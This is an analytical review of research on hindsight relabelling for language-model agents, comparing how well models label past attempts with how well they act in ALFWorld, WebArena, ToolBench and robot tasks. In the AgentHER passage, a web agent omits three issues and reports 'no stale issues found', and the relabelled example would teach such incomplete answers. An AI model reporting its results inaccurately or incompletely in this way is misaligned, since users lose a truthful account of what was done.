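| 1B, preference training (DPO) | 84.5 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| 1B, DPO plus Hindsight Supervised Learning | 92.9 | 95.3 | 75.4 | 70.3 |

BAGEL is an older method in which the same 70B model labels and filters the agent's attempts once, before training. DPO trains the agent to prefer expert demonstrations to its own failures.

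Li and colleagues argue that these results show that acting is harder than relabelling, since the 70B model is much less useful when it acts or writes demonstrations than when it relabels. This is convincing as a practical finding for ALFWorld, where a developer with a 70B model and a small agent to train would get more from the large model's labels than from its actions.

The table is weaker evidence about difficulty because it contains no labelling scores. Li and colleagues give no label accuracy for WebShop. In PlanCraft, the observation names the item the agent crafted, so they used the model only to infer the recipe. The direct comparison therefore rests on ALFWorld alone, with one labelling figure of 90% and two acting scores.

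### Precision without recall

The 90% is the precision of the labels. Li and colleagues don't report recall, the share of reached goals that the model named. Recall would be 90% if the attempts behind the 200 sampled labels had reached 200 goals in total, but 30% if they had reached 600.

Recall is a closer match to an acting score than precision is. An acting score is the share of requested goals that the agent reached, and the agent doesn't choose those goals. Recall is similar because the attempts determine the goals to be found. Precision is measured over the goals the model names, so the model can change the denominator by naming only those it is sure of. If it wrongly answers that an attempt reached nothing, its precision doesn't fall.

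An agent that could choose its tasks would look far better too. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* lists the number of unseen tasks of each type. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) gives success rates by task type for Gemma-4-26B acting with ReAct, and *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives them for Qwen3-235B, also with ReAct.

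| Goal type | Unseen tasks | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 24 | 95.8% | 96% |
| Clean it first | 31 | 0% | 55% |
| Heat it first | 23 | 0% | 57% |
| Cool it first | 21 | 0% | 38% |
| Examine it under a lamp | 18 | 0% | 78% |
| Put two objects somewhere | 17 | 23.5% | 41% |
| All | 134 | 20.1% | 61% |

Gemma's overall success rate is almost the same as the 20.9% in Li and colleagues' comparison. But on simple "put" goals, its success rate is higher than the 70B model's labelling accuracy.

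The relabelled demonstrations are skewed towards these easy goals. Li and colleagues found that relabelling added "put" goals most often, about twice as often as "put two", although the two are about equally common in the expert data. "Examine" made up less than 5%. A fair comparison would weight label accuracy and the 70B model's acting score by the same mix of goals, but Li and colleagues broke down only label accuracy by goal type.

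The attempts also differ. The 70B model labelled the 1B agent's attempts at training tasks, but its acting score comes from its own attempts at test tasks. The 1B agent had already learned from expert demonstrations, so its attempts were probably tidier and easier to read than those of an agent that fails four times out of five.

### Clues in the text

The model may also be able to copy its label from the original instruction, which Li and colleagues' illustration of relabelling shows at the top of the attempt the model reads. The copied label would be correct whenever the agent succeeded.

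This could account for a large part of the 90%. The label analysis focused on an agent trained with 800 expert demonstrations. On the seen test tasks, the agent succeeded 62.9% of the time after fine-tuning on those demonstrations alone, and 85.0% of the time with Hindsight Supervised Learning. If the training tasks were about as hard, copying the instruction every time would have been right for between 63% and 85% of the attempts, but it would have missed every goal that the agent reached by accident.

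The model also had only six goal templates to choose from, one for each row of the table above. The relabelling prompt lists them and describes what the agent must do to satisfy each. It also includes instructions to write down the agent's location and inventory after every step, and to check whether each action had any effect.

ALFWorld makes that check easy, because it reports each effect in a stock sentence such as "You clean the cloth 2 using the sinkbasin 1." A short program could use these sentences to track which objects the agent has cleaned, heated or cooled, and output the matching goal as soon as the agent puts one of them somewhere. Li and colleagues don't report how well such a program would do, but judging by the mistake they print, it might well beat the 70B model.

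In that example, the agent picks up a tomato, walks to the open fridge and gives the command to cool the tomato with it. The observation confirms that the tomato has been cooled. The attempt ends with the agent still holding the tomato, but the model labelled it "put a cool tomato in fridge". A program that required a sentence about putting the tomato down before giving that label would not have made this mistake.

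The error also shows a limit to the argument from hindsight. In a real kitchen, one cools a tomato by leaving it in the fridge, and the prompt describes cooling as putting the object inside. In ALFWorld, the cooling command leaves the tomato in the agent's hand, and no observation mentions this. Labelling the attempt correctly therefore required knowing this rule, which is part of the environment dynamics.

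If a few lines of code can relabel ALFWorld attempts, then relabelling them is easy, as the hypothesis predicts. But it would be easy because ALFWorld reports the result of each action, and few websites or code repositories report results this consistently.

### How well a 70B model can act

The low acting scores are the most doubtful part of the comparison. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier Llama-3.1-70B on the standard 134 test tasks, also with ReAct and one worked example. The model completed 81.3%, four times the share that Li and colleagues report for Llama-3.3-70B. It still completed 53.7% without writing any thoughts. The original *ReAct* paper (2022) reported 71% in its best trial on the unseen tasks, using a model from the same year.

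If 81% is closer to what a 70B model can achieve when acting, the gap between relabelling and acting shrinks from about 69 points to about 9, before any correction for the mix of goals or the missing recall. Li and colleagues publish their prompts for relabelling but not their prompt for acting, so it is hard to tell why the acting score is low.

Acting scores in ALFWorld vary widely with the set-up. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3-235B scores 61% with ReAct and 97% with the method the paper introduces. It gives no ReAct scores for Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1, because those models kept writing commands that ALFWorld didn't recognise. The worked examples matter too. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct helps when someone picks them to suit the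 specific task.

Results can differ widely even for the same model and method. In Kim and colleagues' own method, the agent reflects on its current state in relation to the goal before each action, and they report that Llama-3.1-8B completes 60.5% of the tasks. When Jung and Jung (2026) retested the same model and method as a baseline in *SGG-ReflAct*, they got about 36%.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, show how much an agent's success can depend on exact spelling. When they removed the list of permitted actions from the prompts of six models, some of them highly trained, none completed a task. One trained agent, for example, tried to go to "coffee table 1" when the environment's name for it was "coffeetable 1". An extra space can make an agent's action fail, whereas a person checking labels will accept "put a mug on a fridge" even if the mug is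 inside the fridge.

An agent also has to make many correct choices, while labelling takes a single answer. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that expert attempts in ALFWorld take 10.1 turns on average. If any wrong step made the task fail and errors were independent, an agent that chose correctly 90% of the time would complete about 35% of ten-step tasks, close to the model's 33.57% on the seen tasks. The model could therefore be about as accurate at choosing an action as at naming a goal and still complete only a third of the seen tasks.

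### Acting after training

In the same experiments, the 1B agent, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, acts far better than the large model, completing 79.5% of seen and 75.9% of unseen tasks. This is probably because the demonstrations taught it the commands, the usual places to find things and the routine for each type of task. The agent is unlikely to be better at planning than a model 70 times its size.

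Other researchers have found the same with other models and training methods. Chen and Chen report that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.0% to 79.1% on the unseen tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 91.8%. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), models of the same two sizes reach 90.1% and 96.1%. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) reports 97.8% for a trained Llama-3-8B. Recent models without such training still vary widely. *GraphACM* (2026) reports 80.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and 53.9% for GPT-5.4-mini.

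Chen and Chen also wrote a script that uses no language model. It looks for the object in a fixed order, based on where objects of that kind usually were in the training games. At each location it checks only whether the object is there, and once it has the object it follows a fixed routine for that type of task. The script solved all 134 unseen tasks and 138 of the 140 seen ones. So acting in ALFWorld, like relabelling, is easy for anyone who knows the conventions.

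With Hindsight Supervised Learning, the 1B agent completes 96.3% of the unseen tasks, and the labels it learned from have 90% precision. Using these figures to compare acting with relabelling is unfair to relabelling, because the agent had thousands of demonstrations and the relabelling model had none. Li and colleagues compare the two jobs without training a model for either, but their results depend on the model's prior knowledge of ALFWorld as well as the difficulty of each job.

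### Where the training gains come from

The trained agent's improvement might still be indirect evidence that the labels are good. Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributes. The figures below are success rates from their main runs, with 800 expert demonstrations and with the full set of more than 3,200.

| Training of the 1B agent | 800, seen | 800, unseen | Full, seen | Full, unseen |
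|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 62.9 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 |
| Full method | 85.0 | 83.6 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| No masking | 62.9 | 58.2 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| No reweighting | 82.1 | 80.0 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Only failed attempts, relabelled with the final goal | 79.3 | 67.9 | 75.7 | 70.2 |

With 800 demonstrations, relabelling without masking gives almost no benefit. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak agent often wanders back and forth, so its attempts are poor examples even with the right label. With the full set of demonstrations, relabelling helps even without masking, by 5 points on seen tasks and 12 on unseen ones.

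Masking relies on the same 70B model judging actions in hindsight, so it doesn't count against the general idea that judging is easier than producing. But marking an action as relevant is a different task from naming a goal, and the paper doesn't report how accurate the marks are.

The last row is harder to explain. With the full set, relabelling only the failures, as earlier methods did, produces a worse agent than not relabelling. Li and colleagues point out that a stronger agent produces fewer failures to learn from, which explains why relabelling might not help, but not why it would hurt. Part of the loss may be chance, because plain fine-tuning varies by about four points between runs on the unseen tasks. Either way, correct labels on failures don't guarantee a better agent.

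The full method has two other advantages over plain fine-tuning. It trains the fine-tuned agent further, partly on the same expert demonstrations, and it adds fresh attempts by the current agent. Fresh attempts alone can't explain the gain, since an agent trained on its own successes got worse. To isolate the effect of the 70B model's labels, one would have to replace them with labels from a simple program while keeping the amount of training, the fresh attempts and the masking the same. If the agent improved just as much, the gains would show that relabelling helps, but not that the 70B model is particularly good at it.

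### Limits that Li and colleagues acknowledge

Li and colleagues say the method depends on a powerful model for its labels, and that more complex tasks may require training that model too. They tested only Llama-3 models on three benchmarks and found smaller gains where tasks are short and allow few goals. The method still needs expert demonstrations to keep training stable.

All three benchmarks come with a predefined set of goals. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), which extends relabelling to whole routes through a building, makes the same point about the method. In an open-ended setting, the model would have to decide what counts as a goal. Li and colleagues add that an accidental goal may be worthless to users or even malicious, so a correctly labelled sequence isn't always a good demonstration.

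They also mention the extra computation. In each training step, collecting attempts took 11.5 seconds on average, relabelling them took 62 seconds and updating the agent took 24 seconds. Relabelling took more than five times as long as acting, presumably mainly because a far larger model did it. It was therefore not easier in the sense of needing less computation, whatever the labels show about accuracy.

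### A matched test

A better test would use the same model, goals and attempts to compare acting with relabelling. It could start with an equal number of instructions for each of the six goal types. The model would attempt every task, then read its own attempts with the instructions removed and name the goals each one reached. The simulator holds the full state of the house, so a program can check these labels by listing the goals each attempt actually reached.

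The program needs a rule for overlapping goals. An agent that puts a clean cloth on the toilet has also put a cloth on the toilet, and if both count, a model that names only the first has a recall of 50%. The program also needs a rule for goals that the agent reaches and then undoes. Li and colleagues count these goals because they cut the attempt off as soon as the agent succeeds.

For each goal type, the main comparison would be between the share of instructions the model fulfils and the share of reached goals it names (recall). Precision should be reported alongside recall, because a model could get perfect recall by naming every possible goal. The test should also include successful attempts by Chen and Chen's script, because a model that never cools anything produces no attempts in which it could recognise a cooled mug.

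The test should give the model the same help with acting as with relabelling. The relabelling prompt in Li and colleagues' experiment has the model track the agent's location and inventory. Kim and colleagues gave agents similar help by having them reflect on their state, and the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 29.1% with ReAct to 60.5%. The test should also compare the two jobs after training, with one copy of the model learning to act and another learning to relabel from the same number of examples. Training for one job may do little for the other. Relabelling requires reading the outcomes of actions, but when an action silently failed, the best trained agent in Chen and Chen's tests retried it in only 13 of 403 cases.

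Every score needs a trivial baseline next to it:

- For acting, the baseline is Chen and Chen's script.
- For relabelling, it is a program that matches the stock sentences, and a second one that copies the instruction in any version of the test that leaves it in.

In ordinary ALFWorld, both the script and the sentence-matching program would probably score close to 100%, so it would be hard to tell reasoning from familiarity. Chen and Chen made the environment harder for agents by having 30% of object-handling actions fail without changing anything. Their script's success rate on the unseen tasks fell from 100% to 33.6%, and returned to 100% when the script repeated any action that produced the message "Nothing happens."

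The equivalent for relabelling would be to delete the stock sentences that report each effect. The model would then have to infer what the agent had done from later observations, such as a mug in the fridge when the agent reopens it. Some effects would not show up later, so the scoring would have to exclude them. If the model still named goals more reliably than it reached them, the advantage would come from reasoning in hindsight. If it no longer did, the stock sentences would be the more likely explanation for the 90%.

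## Other relabelling systems: label quality and training gains

Li and colleagues measured their 90% precision in a simulated household where most results are reported in stock sentences. Other researchers have relabelled attempts by web agents, game-playing agents and robots, where it can be harder to tell what the agent did. Their results are evidence about the hypothesis only to the extent that we know how good the labels were, how well the same model acts, and how much of any training gain came from correct labels. Most of the papers report only one or two of these.

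### Labels that contain errors

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trains its labeller from scratch alongside the agent. The agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects, sees only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it, and gets instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball." When it picks up the right object, the instruction is a correct label for that episode. The labeller learns from these successes to predict the instruction from the final state. After 1,000 successes, the labeller starts writing new instructions for the failed episodes.

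At that point, only about 18% of its labels were right. With 5,000 successes, 70% were right, and accuracy peaked at 78% while the agent was training. Without relabelling, the agent still succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps. With perfect labels from a program, it soon picked up the right object 40% of the time, and it did nearly as well with the learned labeller.

This is one of the fairer comparisons of labelling with acting, because both networks started with no knowledge and learned from the same episodes. It supports the version of the hypothesis in which judging takes less training data than acting. But the labeller saw the right answer for every episode it trained on, while the agent received only a reward, and only when it happened to succeed. The labeller also made an easy kind of judgement, since it only had to describe one final state and didn't have to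 follow a sequence of events.

In a separate test, Cideron and colleagues took perfect labels and swapped each of the four attributes (shade, size, color and type) for a wrong one with probability p. The chance that all four attributes are right is then (1 − p)⁴, which is 41% for p = 0.2 and only 6% for p = 0.5. Yet with p = 0.5 the agent performed 80% as well as with perfect labels, so an agent can improve a great deal even when nearly all its labels contain at least one error. A label with two right attributes is still useful because, on average, 1.7 attributes are enough to single out an object.

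Some labelling errors do much more harm than others, as Sumers, Marino and colleagues found in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023). They used Flamingo, a model that reads images and text, to teach the names of ten objects to an agent that could already lift things in a simulated 3D house. The agent lifted objects of its own choosing in about 10,000 episodes, and Flamingo named the object in the final image of each. The agent then trained on its own movements, each paired with an instruction made of "Lift a" and Flamingo's answer.

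| Labels | Share correct | Agent's success, all labels | Agent's success, most confident half of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, no examples in the prompt | 54.7% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| Flamingo, 32 examples in the prompt | 77.2% | 52.9% | 78.6% |
| Perfect labels | 100% | 97.9% | – |

With examples in the prompt, Flamingo named the right object more often, but the agent trained on its labels did worse. Without examples, its mistakes were often labels such as "ping pong paddle" for a racket, which did little harm because nobody later asked the agent to lift a ping pong paddle. The examples led Flamingo to answer with one of the ten names even when its confidence was low, and it often named something in the background. Labelling a lifted plane as a car, for example, might teach the agent to lift a plane when told to lift a car.

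Each episode ends with one lifted object, so the share of correct labels in the table is the recall. The examples raised recall but lowered precision, which Sumers and colleagues calculated only over labels that name one of the ten objects. They estimated that, across the ten objects and four sets of labels, precision affected the agent's success nearly ten times as much as recall did. Developers therefore have good reason to discard doubtful labels, even though recall is the fairer measure to compare with acting.

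A label can also be wrong because the labelling model uses a different convention from the task's. When Sumers and colleagues asked Flamingo whether objects were food or toys, it often called the food a toy because the rendered fruit looked like toy fruit. Adding examples to the prompt clarified the question and raised the success rate of the agent trained on Flamingo's labels from 60.8% to 73.3% with six examples and to 82.8% with twelve.

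### Testing a label by acting on it

One way to check a label is to give it to an agent as an instruction. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024), which Li and colleagues later used as a baseline, does this with a single model, PaLM-2, for every step. The model explores a website or a set of tools without an instruction, writes an instruction that fits what it did, tries to carry it out, and then labels the new attempt. It repeats this until it judges that the instruction and the attempt match, for up to five rounds. The agent later gets the matching pairs as worked examples in its prompt.

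Murty and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web pages for tasks such as booking a flight. The examples raised the average score from 46.8 to 61.0. With only one round of labelling and the same filter, the score was 53.0, so more than half of the gain came from acting on the labels and labelling again.

The model's own filter missed some examples whose actions didn't achieve their instruction. When Murty and colleagues removed these, the score rose by another 7 points. This gain doesn't show whether PaLM-2 had labelled the attempts wrongly or had carried out good instructions badly.

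*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method in which GPT-4o rewrites the attempt as well as the goal. In the paper's example, an agent in a text-based grid world fails to pick up a grey key but sees a grey star on the way. GPT-4o then writes a plan for picking up the star, which the agent never tried to do. This loses part of the advantage of hindsight, because the record shows where the star is but not whether the plan works.

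To find out, Hu and colleagues gave 40 of these plans to the agent, which also ran on GPT-4o. It reached the goal in 34 cases, or 85%. In four of the six failures the agent strayed from the plan, and in the other two the plan contained an impossible step. GPT-4o therefore made fewer fatal errors writing the plans than following them, as the hypothesis predicts, but six failures are too few to establish a difference. A success also doesn't prove that the plan was right, because the agent has up to 64 steps to reach an object in this environment and might have found it even with a wrong plan.

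ECHO's average reward in the grid world was 80% higher than ReAct's and 42% higher than the next best method's. Part of the advantage over ReAct probably comes just from memory, because the objects start each task in the same places. ECHO did less well in PeopleJoinQA, where an agent answers questions by contacting simulated colleagues. The most accurate method there was Reflexion, in which the agent writes itself general notes about its mistakes.

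In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a failed attempt and writes a task that the attempt would have solved. The agent then tries this new task from the beginning. About half of the failures become successes this way, which raises the share of successes in the training material from 50% to about 66%.

If the new task label always matched the old attempt and the agent always repeated that attempt, every new run would succeed. A run could fail because the label is inaccurate or because the agent acts differently the next time. Kirtania and colleagues consider such variation useful because it exposes behavior that the first run didn't show. But it also makes the success rate of the new runs a poor measure of label accuracy.

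BREW turns all these runs into written advice that the agent can look up, without changing the model. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the advice raised the success rate of an agent using OpenAI's o3 from 53.3% to 61.7%. Relabelling is only one part of the method, but Kirtania and colleagues report that it helped on all three of their benchmarks.

### Precision and rejected labels

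*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on label quality. It uses failed attempts by GPT-3.5-turbo, which Ding chose because a weak agent fails in many different ways. Of these, 3,000 come from WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites such as a shop and the code-hosting service GitLab. Another 5,000 come from ToolBench, where agents call online services to answer requests. The method has three main steps.

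1. A detector discards attempts that crashed or that contain serious reasoning errors.
2. GPT-4o-mini lists what the agent achieved, writes an instruction that the attempt would have fulfilled, and rates its confidence in it.
3. Qwen2.5-72B reads the new instruction and the full attempt, and gives its own rating. The method accepts the instruction if both ratings reach a threshold.

If no instruction passes both models' checks, the method may keep one that GPT-4o-mini rated slightly below the threshold, so not every accepted instruction has passed both.

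Three doctoral students rated a sample of 200 new instructions from each benchmark. When GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, 94.1% of the accepted WebArena instructions and 92.3% of the accepted ToolBench instructions were valid. Adding Qwen2.5-72B as a second judge raised these shares to 97.1% and 96.0%. Using Qwen2.5-72B twice with different random settings, instead of two different models, helped less, with 95.6% of the WebArena labels correct.

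We can calculate the drawback of this precision from the WebArena sample. In the table, we assume that every instruction accepted by both models also passed GPT-4o-mini alone.

| WebArena instructions | Number | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both models | 137 | 133 | 4 |
| Accepted by GPT-4o-mini only | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Rejected by the confidence filter | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| All | 200 | 171 | 29 |

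Before any filtering by confidence, 171 of the 200 instructions were valid, or 85.5%. The filters raised this to 97.1% but discarded 38 of the 171 valid instructions. The check by Qwen2.5-72B removed 26 valid instructions to get rid of 6 invalid ones. (The ToolBench percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of instructions, so the same calculation isn't possible there.)

This trade is reasonable for training, since precision mattered much more than recall in the Flamingo experiment. The 85.5% is a better measure of how well a model can label attempts than the 97.1%, because it includes the cases in which the model was unsure, but it still leaves out the attempts that the detector discarded.

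Counting every failed attempt gives a lower figure. The method accepted labels for 71.5% of the WebArena failures, and if 97.1% of those labels were valid, about 69% of the failures received a correct label. For ToolBench, the method accepted labels for 75.5% of the failures, and about 72% received a correct one. These figures are closer to recall than precision is, but they aren't recall, because some of the rejected attempts may have achieved nothing worth labelling.

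Ding also reports how well some of the models act without further training. Qwen2.5-72B, which checked the labels, completed 20.9% of the WebArena test tasks and 60.1% of the ToolBench ones. GPT-4o completed 13.7% and 53.2%. Labelling went about equally well on both benchmarks, although Qwen2.5-72B completed tasks about three times as often on ToolBench as on WebArena, and GPT-4o about four times as often. The difficulty of the original task seems to have had little effect on label quality, probably because the labelling model can choose which achievement to name.

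Relabelling the 3,000 WebArena failures also cost only $2.98, and Ding calculates that relabelling and training a small model together cost less than 200 new attempts by GPT-4o. But in the ALFWorld experiments, relabelling took longer than acting because a 70B model labelled the attempts of a 1B agent. Whether relabelling takes less computation than acting therefore depends largely on which model does each.

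### Instructions that fit the failure

In Ding's ToolBench example, a user wants a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that is open after 9 pm on Sundays and has a vegan menu. The agent finds no such place. The new instruction asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu and drops the Michelin star and the late Sunday opening. This label may be accurate, but it leaves out the conditions that made the task hard. A high score on such labels doesn't show that a model could tell whether an agent had met the original conditions.

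In the more troubling WebArena example, the user wants a list of open GitLab issues that nobody has updated in the last 30 days. The agent finds 11 open issues, filters for the recently updated ones and gets 8. It then reports "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found." Three of the 11 issues are missing from the filtered list, so the agent probably overlooked the ones the user wanted.

The new instruction asks for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it because the agent had retrieved all 11 issues, even though its final report covers only 8. An agent that trains on this example learns to give an incomplete answer. GPT-4o-mini rated the instruction from a summary of what the agent had achieved. Qwen2.5-72B was given the complete record, but apparently checked whether the information appeared there rather than whether the agent had reported it to the user.

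Failures also become harder to relabel as agents improve. Ding trained Qwen2.5-7B on the relabelled failures of GPT-3.5-turbo, then collected and relabelled the trained model's own failures for two more rounds. Over the three rounds, the share of accepted labels fell from 71.5% to 68.4% and then 66.0%, and the gains in success on WebArena were 8.7, 1.4 and 0.3 points. A labelling score measured on a weak agent's failures therefore probably overstates how well the same method would label a strong agent's.

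### Gains from deliberately wrong labels

An agent that improves after training on relabelled attempts may have learned from the labels which actions fulfil which instructions. It may also have learned things that don't depend on the labels, such as which commands a website accepts. Researchers can separate the two effects by training an agent on the same attempts paired with the wrong instructions.

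*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on policies that control a robot arm from camera images and an instruction. In the simulations, the robot makes eight attempts at each instruction, and the training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, they all score the same and the policy learns nothing from them.

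To learn more from failures, their method adds a new instruction for every group of eight attempts with fewer than seven successes. Qwen3-VL-235B watches a video of one failed attempt, with a list of the objects in the scene, and writes an instruction for what the robot did. For example, if the robot was told to put a green container in a bowl but put the tape there instead, the new instruction is "put the tape in the bowl." The model can answer "Nothing" if the robot touched no object. It then judges all eight attempts against the new instruction, and can answer that it is unsure. The robot learned more slowly when Xu and colleagues removed either the "Nothing" option or the unsure option.

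In simulation, relabelling matched the final performance of plain GRPO with about a fifth of the attempts. On a real robot, success at the container task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for plain GRPO. In another simulated task, closing a microwave, the relabelled policy eventually reached 94%. When Xu and colleagues gave each group a different group's instruction but kept the attempts and rewards the same, success fell to 0%.

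The same kind of test gave a different result on language-model agents. Murty and colleagues shuffled the instructions among the examples for ToolQA, a set of questions that an agent answers with databases and other tools. Ding replaced the new instructions with random ones.

| Success or score (%) | No relabelling | Wrong instructions | Actual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues, ToolQA | 40.9 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
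| Ding, Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena | 17.8 | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, closing a microwave | 0 | 0 | 94 |

Attempts paired with wrong instructions produced 0.5 of the 1.3 points gained on ToolQA and 2.6 of the 8.7 points gained on WebArena. The ToolQA gain is too small to tell us much. On WebArena, the attempts seem to have helped partly by showing the model how to operate a website. This fits another of Ding's comparisons, in which training on the same 3,000 failures with their original, unfulfilled instructions raised Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 13.9%.

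The robot had already learned how to move from human demonstrations, but it often reached for the wrong object. It still had to learn which behavior belongs to which instruction, which it couldn't learn from wrong labels. Its result is therefore the best evidence of the three that the labels were mostly right. Two further controls support this. Random rewards helped little, and having Qwen3-VL-235B score the attempts against the original instruction also helped little.

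Xu and colleagues also adapted an older method in which the policy imitates relabelled attempts directly. After 20 training steps on one set of tasks, the policy succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% under GRPO without relabelling and 29.1% under their own method. So the choice of training method can matter more than whether attempts are relabelled.

Relabelling can also help by giving the agent easier goals. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent in Craftax, a game of survival and crafting. Qwen3-8B read a text version of each attempt and suggested instructions for it. The trained agent had some success on about 10 of the game's 22 standard instructions, such as "collect wood" and "defeat zombie", and averaged a 33% success rate across all 22.

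An agent trained on the standard instructions, with correct rewards from the game itself, succeeded at fewer than four because it rarely achieved anything that earned a reward. The relabelled agent had goals it could reach, so its advantage is weak evidence of how accurate Qwen3-8B's labels were. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some labels were inaccurate, and they added instructions from fixed rules to compensate.

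Their prompt, "What instruction is this trajectory following?", may have contributed to the errors, because it is about what the agent intended, whereas relabelling depends on what the agent achieved. The reward for a new instruction is based on how similar the instruction is to a text description of each step, as measured by a separate embedding model rather than Qwen3-8B. A low similarity threshold sped up early learning but rewarded half-finished tasks.

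One of their baselines, ELLM, is closer to a test of hindsight because its language model suggests goals before the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for this too, and the agent again succeeded at fewer than four instructions. The same model was more useful when it looked back at what had happened than when it suggested goals in advance. But a sensible goal may still be out of reach, and ELLM had no additional instructions from fixed rules, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

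### Knowledge from a stronger model

When the labelling model is much larger than the agent, a training gain may come from information that the agent lacked. Flamingo has 80 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the agent trained on its labels. Flamingo could already recognise a plane, and the agent learned this from the labels. Sumers and colleagues call their method distillation, the usual term for training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Their result shows that Flamingo can name objects, but Flamingo never controlled the agent's movements, so we can't compare how well it labels with how well it acts.

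A stronger labeller isn't necessary for a gain, however. In Ding's experiments, labels written by GPT-4o-mini and checked by Qwen2.5-72B raised Qwen2.5-72B's own completion rate on the WebArena test tasks to 37.7%, compared with 29.9% after training on successful attempts alone. GPT-4o's rate rose from 22.3% to 29.9%, although the smaller GPT-4o-mini had written the labels. Xu and colleagues replaced their 235B labeller with a 30B one and kept most of the gain on the tasks they tested. The labeller that Cideron and colleagues trained had no outside knowledge.

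In Murty and colleagues' experiments, the same model did both the labelling and the acting, so the new knowledge had to come from the environment. Some websites let a user type a date, while others require several clicks in a calendar, and a model can't tell which until it tries. PaLM-2's average number of failed actions on a date-picking task fell from 1.3 to 0.1 when its prompt included examples from its own exploration. The model learned how the sites worked by acting and seeing what happened, and labelling made those discoveries easier to find and reuse.

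## Experiments that show the model what an action leads to

If acting is hard because agents can't foresee what their actions will lead to, models should predict the results of actions poorly and choose better actions once they have seen the results. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested both predictions on WebArena's simulated websites. Their models are now more than two years old, but few later studies test the explanation as directly.

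### Choosing with and without outcomes

Chae and colleagues sampled 100 WebArena instructions and recorded people carrying them out. Each test question used one step of a recording: the instruction, the current page, the person's action and the page that followed. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the first test, the model read the current page and the action, then chose which of two pages came next. The wrong option was the page from the same recording with the most similar wording. The models averaged 54.75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did hardly better than guessing, and people did far better than the models.

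The models may still have had some idea of what a click does. In the example Chae and colleagues print, the action is a click on "Add to Wish List", and both options are pages titled "My Wish List" with nearly the same links. A model could know that the click opens the wish list and still pick the wrong version of the page. An agent deciding what to click rarely needs to foresee a page in that much detail.

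In the second test, the model had to pick the person's action from a list of ten. Without outcomes, the four models averaged 49%, and GPT-4o scored 53%. When the list also showed the page each action led to, GPT-4o's score rose to 73%. Chae and colleagues describe the gains as "up to 38%", which is a relative figure (20 points is 38% of 53).

The second test supports the proposed mechanism. Given the same instruction and the same ten actions, GPT-4o chose better when it could compare their results instead of predicting them.

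### Whether the outcomes give away the answer

In one sense, the outcomes are meant to reveal the answer. If the instruction is to add a tea to the wish list, and one of the ten pages shows the tea there, the model only has to recognise that the goal has been reached. Choosing an action then amounts to verifying its outcome, so the hypothesis predicts the higher score.

But a model could also find the right answer without judging progress. GPT-4o-mini wrote the nine wrong actions and was instructed to make them wrong. If several of them did nothing, a model could do well by picking an action that changed the page. Chae and colleagues also don't explain how they obtained the pages for the wrong actions. If those pages came from a different process than the recorded page did, they might look different too.

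Hiding the user's instruction would be a simple way to check for this. Without the instruction, a model has no basis for choosing the useful page, so a score well above 10% would mean that something else sets the right option apart. The same check could be used in the condition without outcomes, where a person's action might stand out among nine written by GPT-4o-mini.

The prompts also differed in that the version with outcomes told the model to think about the most promising page first and then choose the action that leads to it, while the version without outcomes told it only to reason step by step. Part of the 20 points may therefore come from better advice on how to choose.

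### The errors that remain

GPT-4o got 47 of the 100 questions wrong when it wasn't shown the outcomes and 27 wrong when it was. Showing it the next page therefore removed fewer than half of its errors, and the rest could have several causes.

Some of the 27 may not be real errors, because GPT-4o-mini may have written actions that would have worked. The test counts only the person's action as right, but a user can often reach a product through either a menu or the search bar.

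Seeing the next page may also not be enough to tell whether an action was good. Opening a menu is useful only if the right entry is in it and the agent then clicks on it. To judge such an action, the model would need to see several steps ahead, as a judge of a finished trajectory can.

Finally, GPT-4o may have misread the instruction or overlooked something on a long page. It would make these mistakes as a judge too, which limits how much hindsight can help. Chae and colleagues don't break down the errors, so we can't tell how common each kind was.

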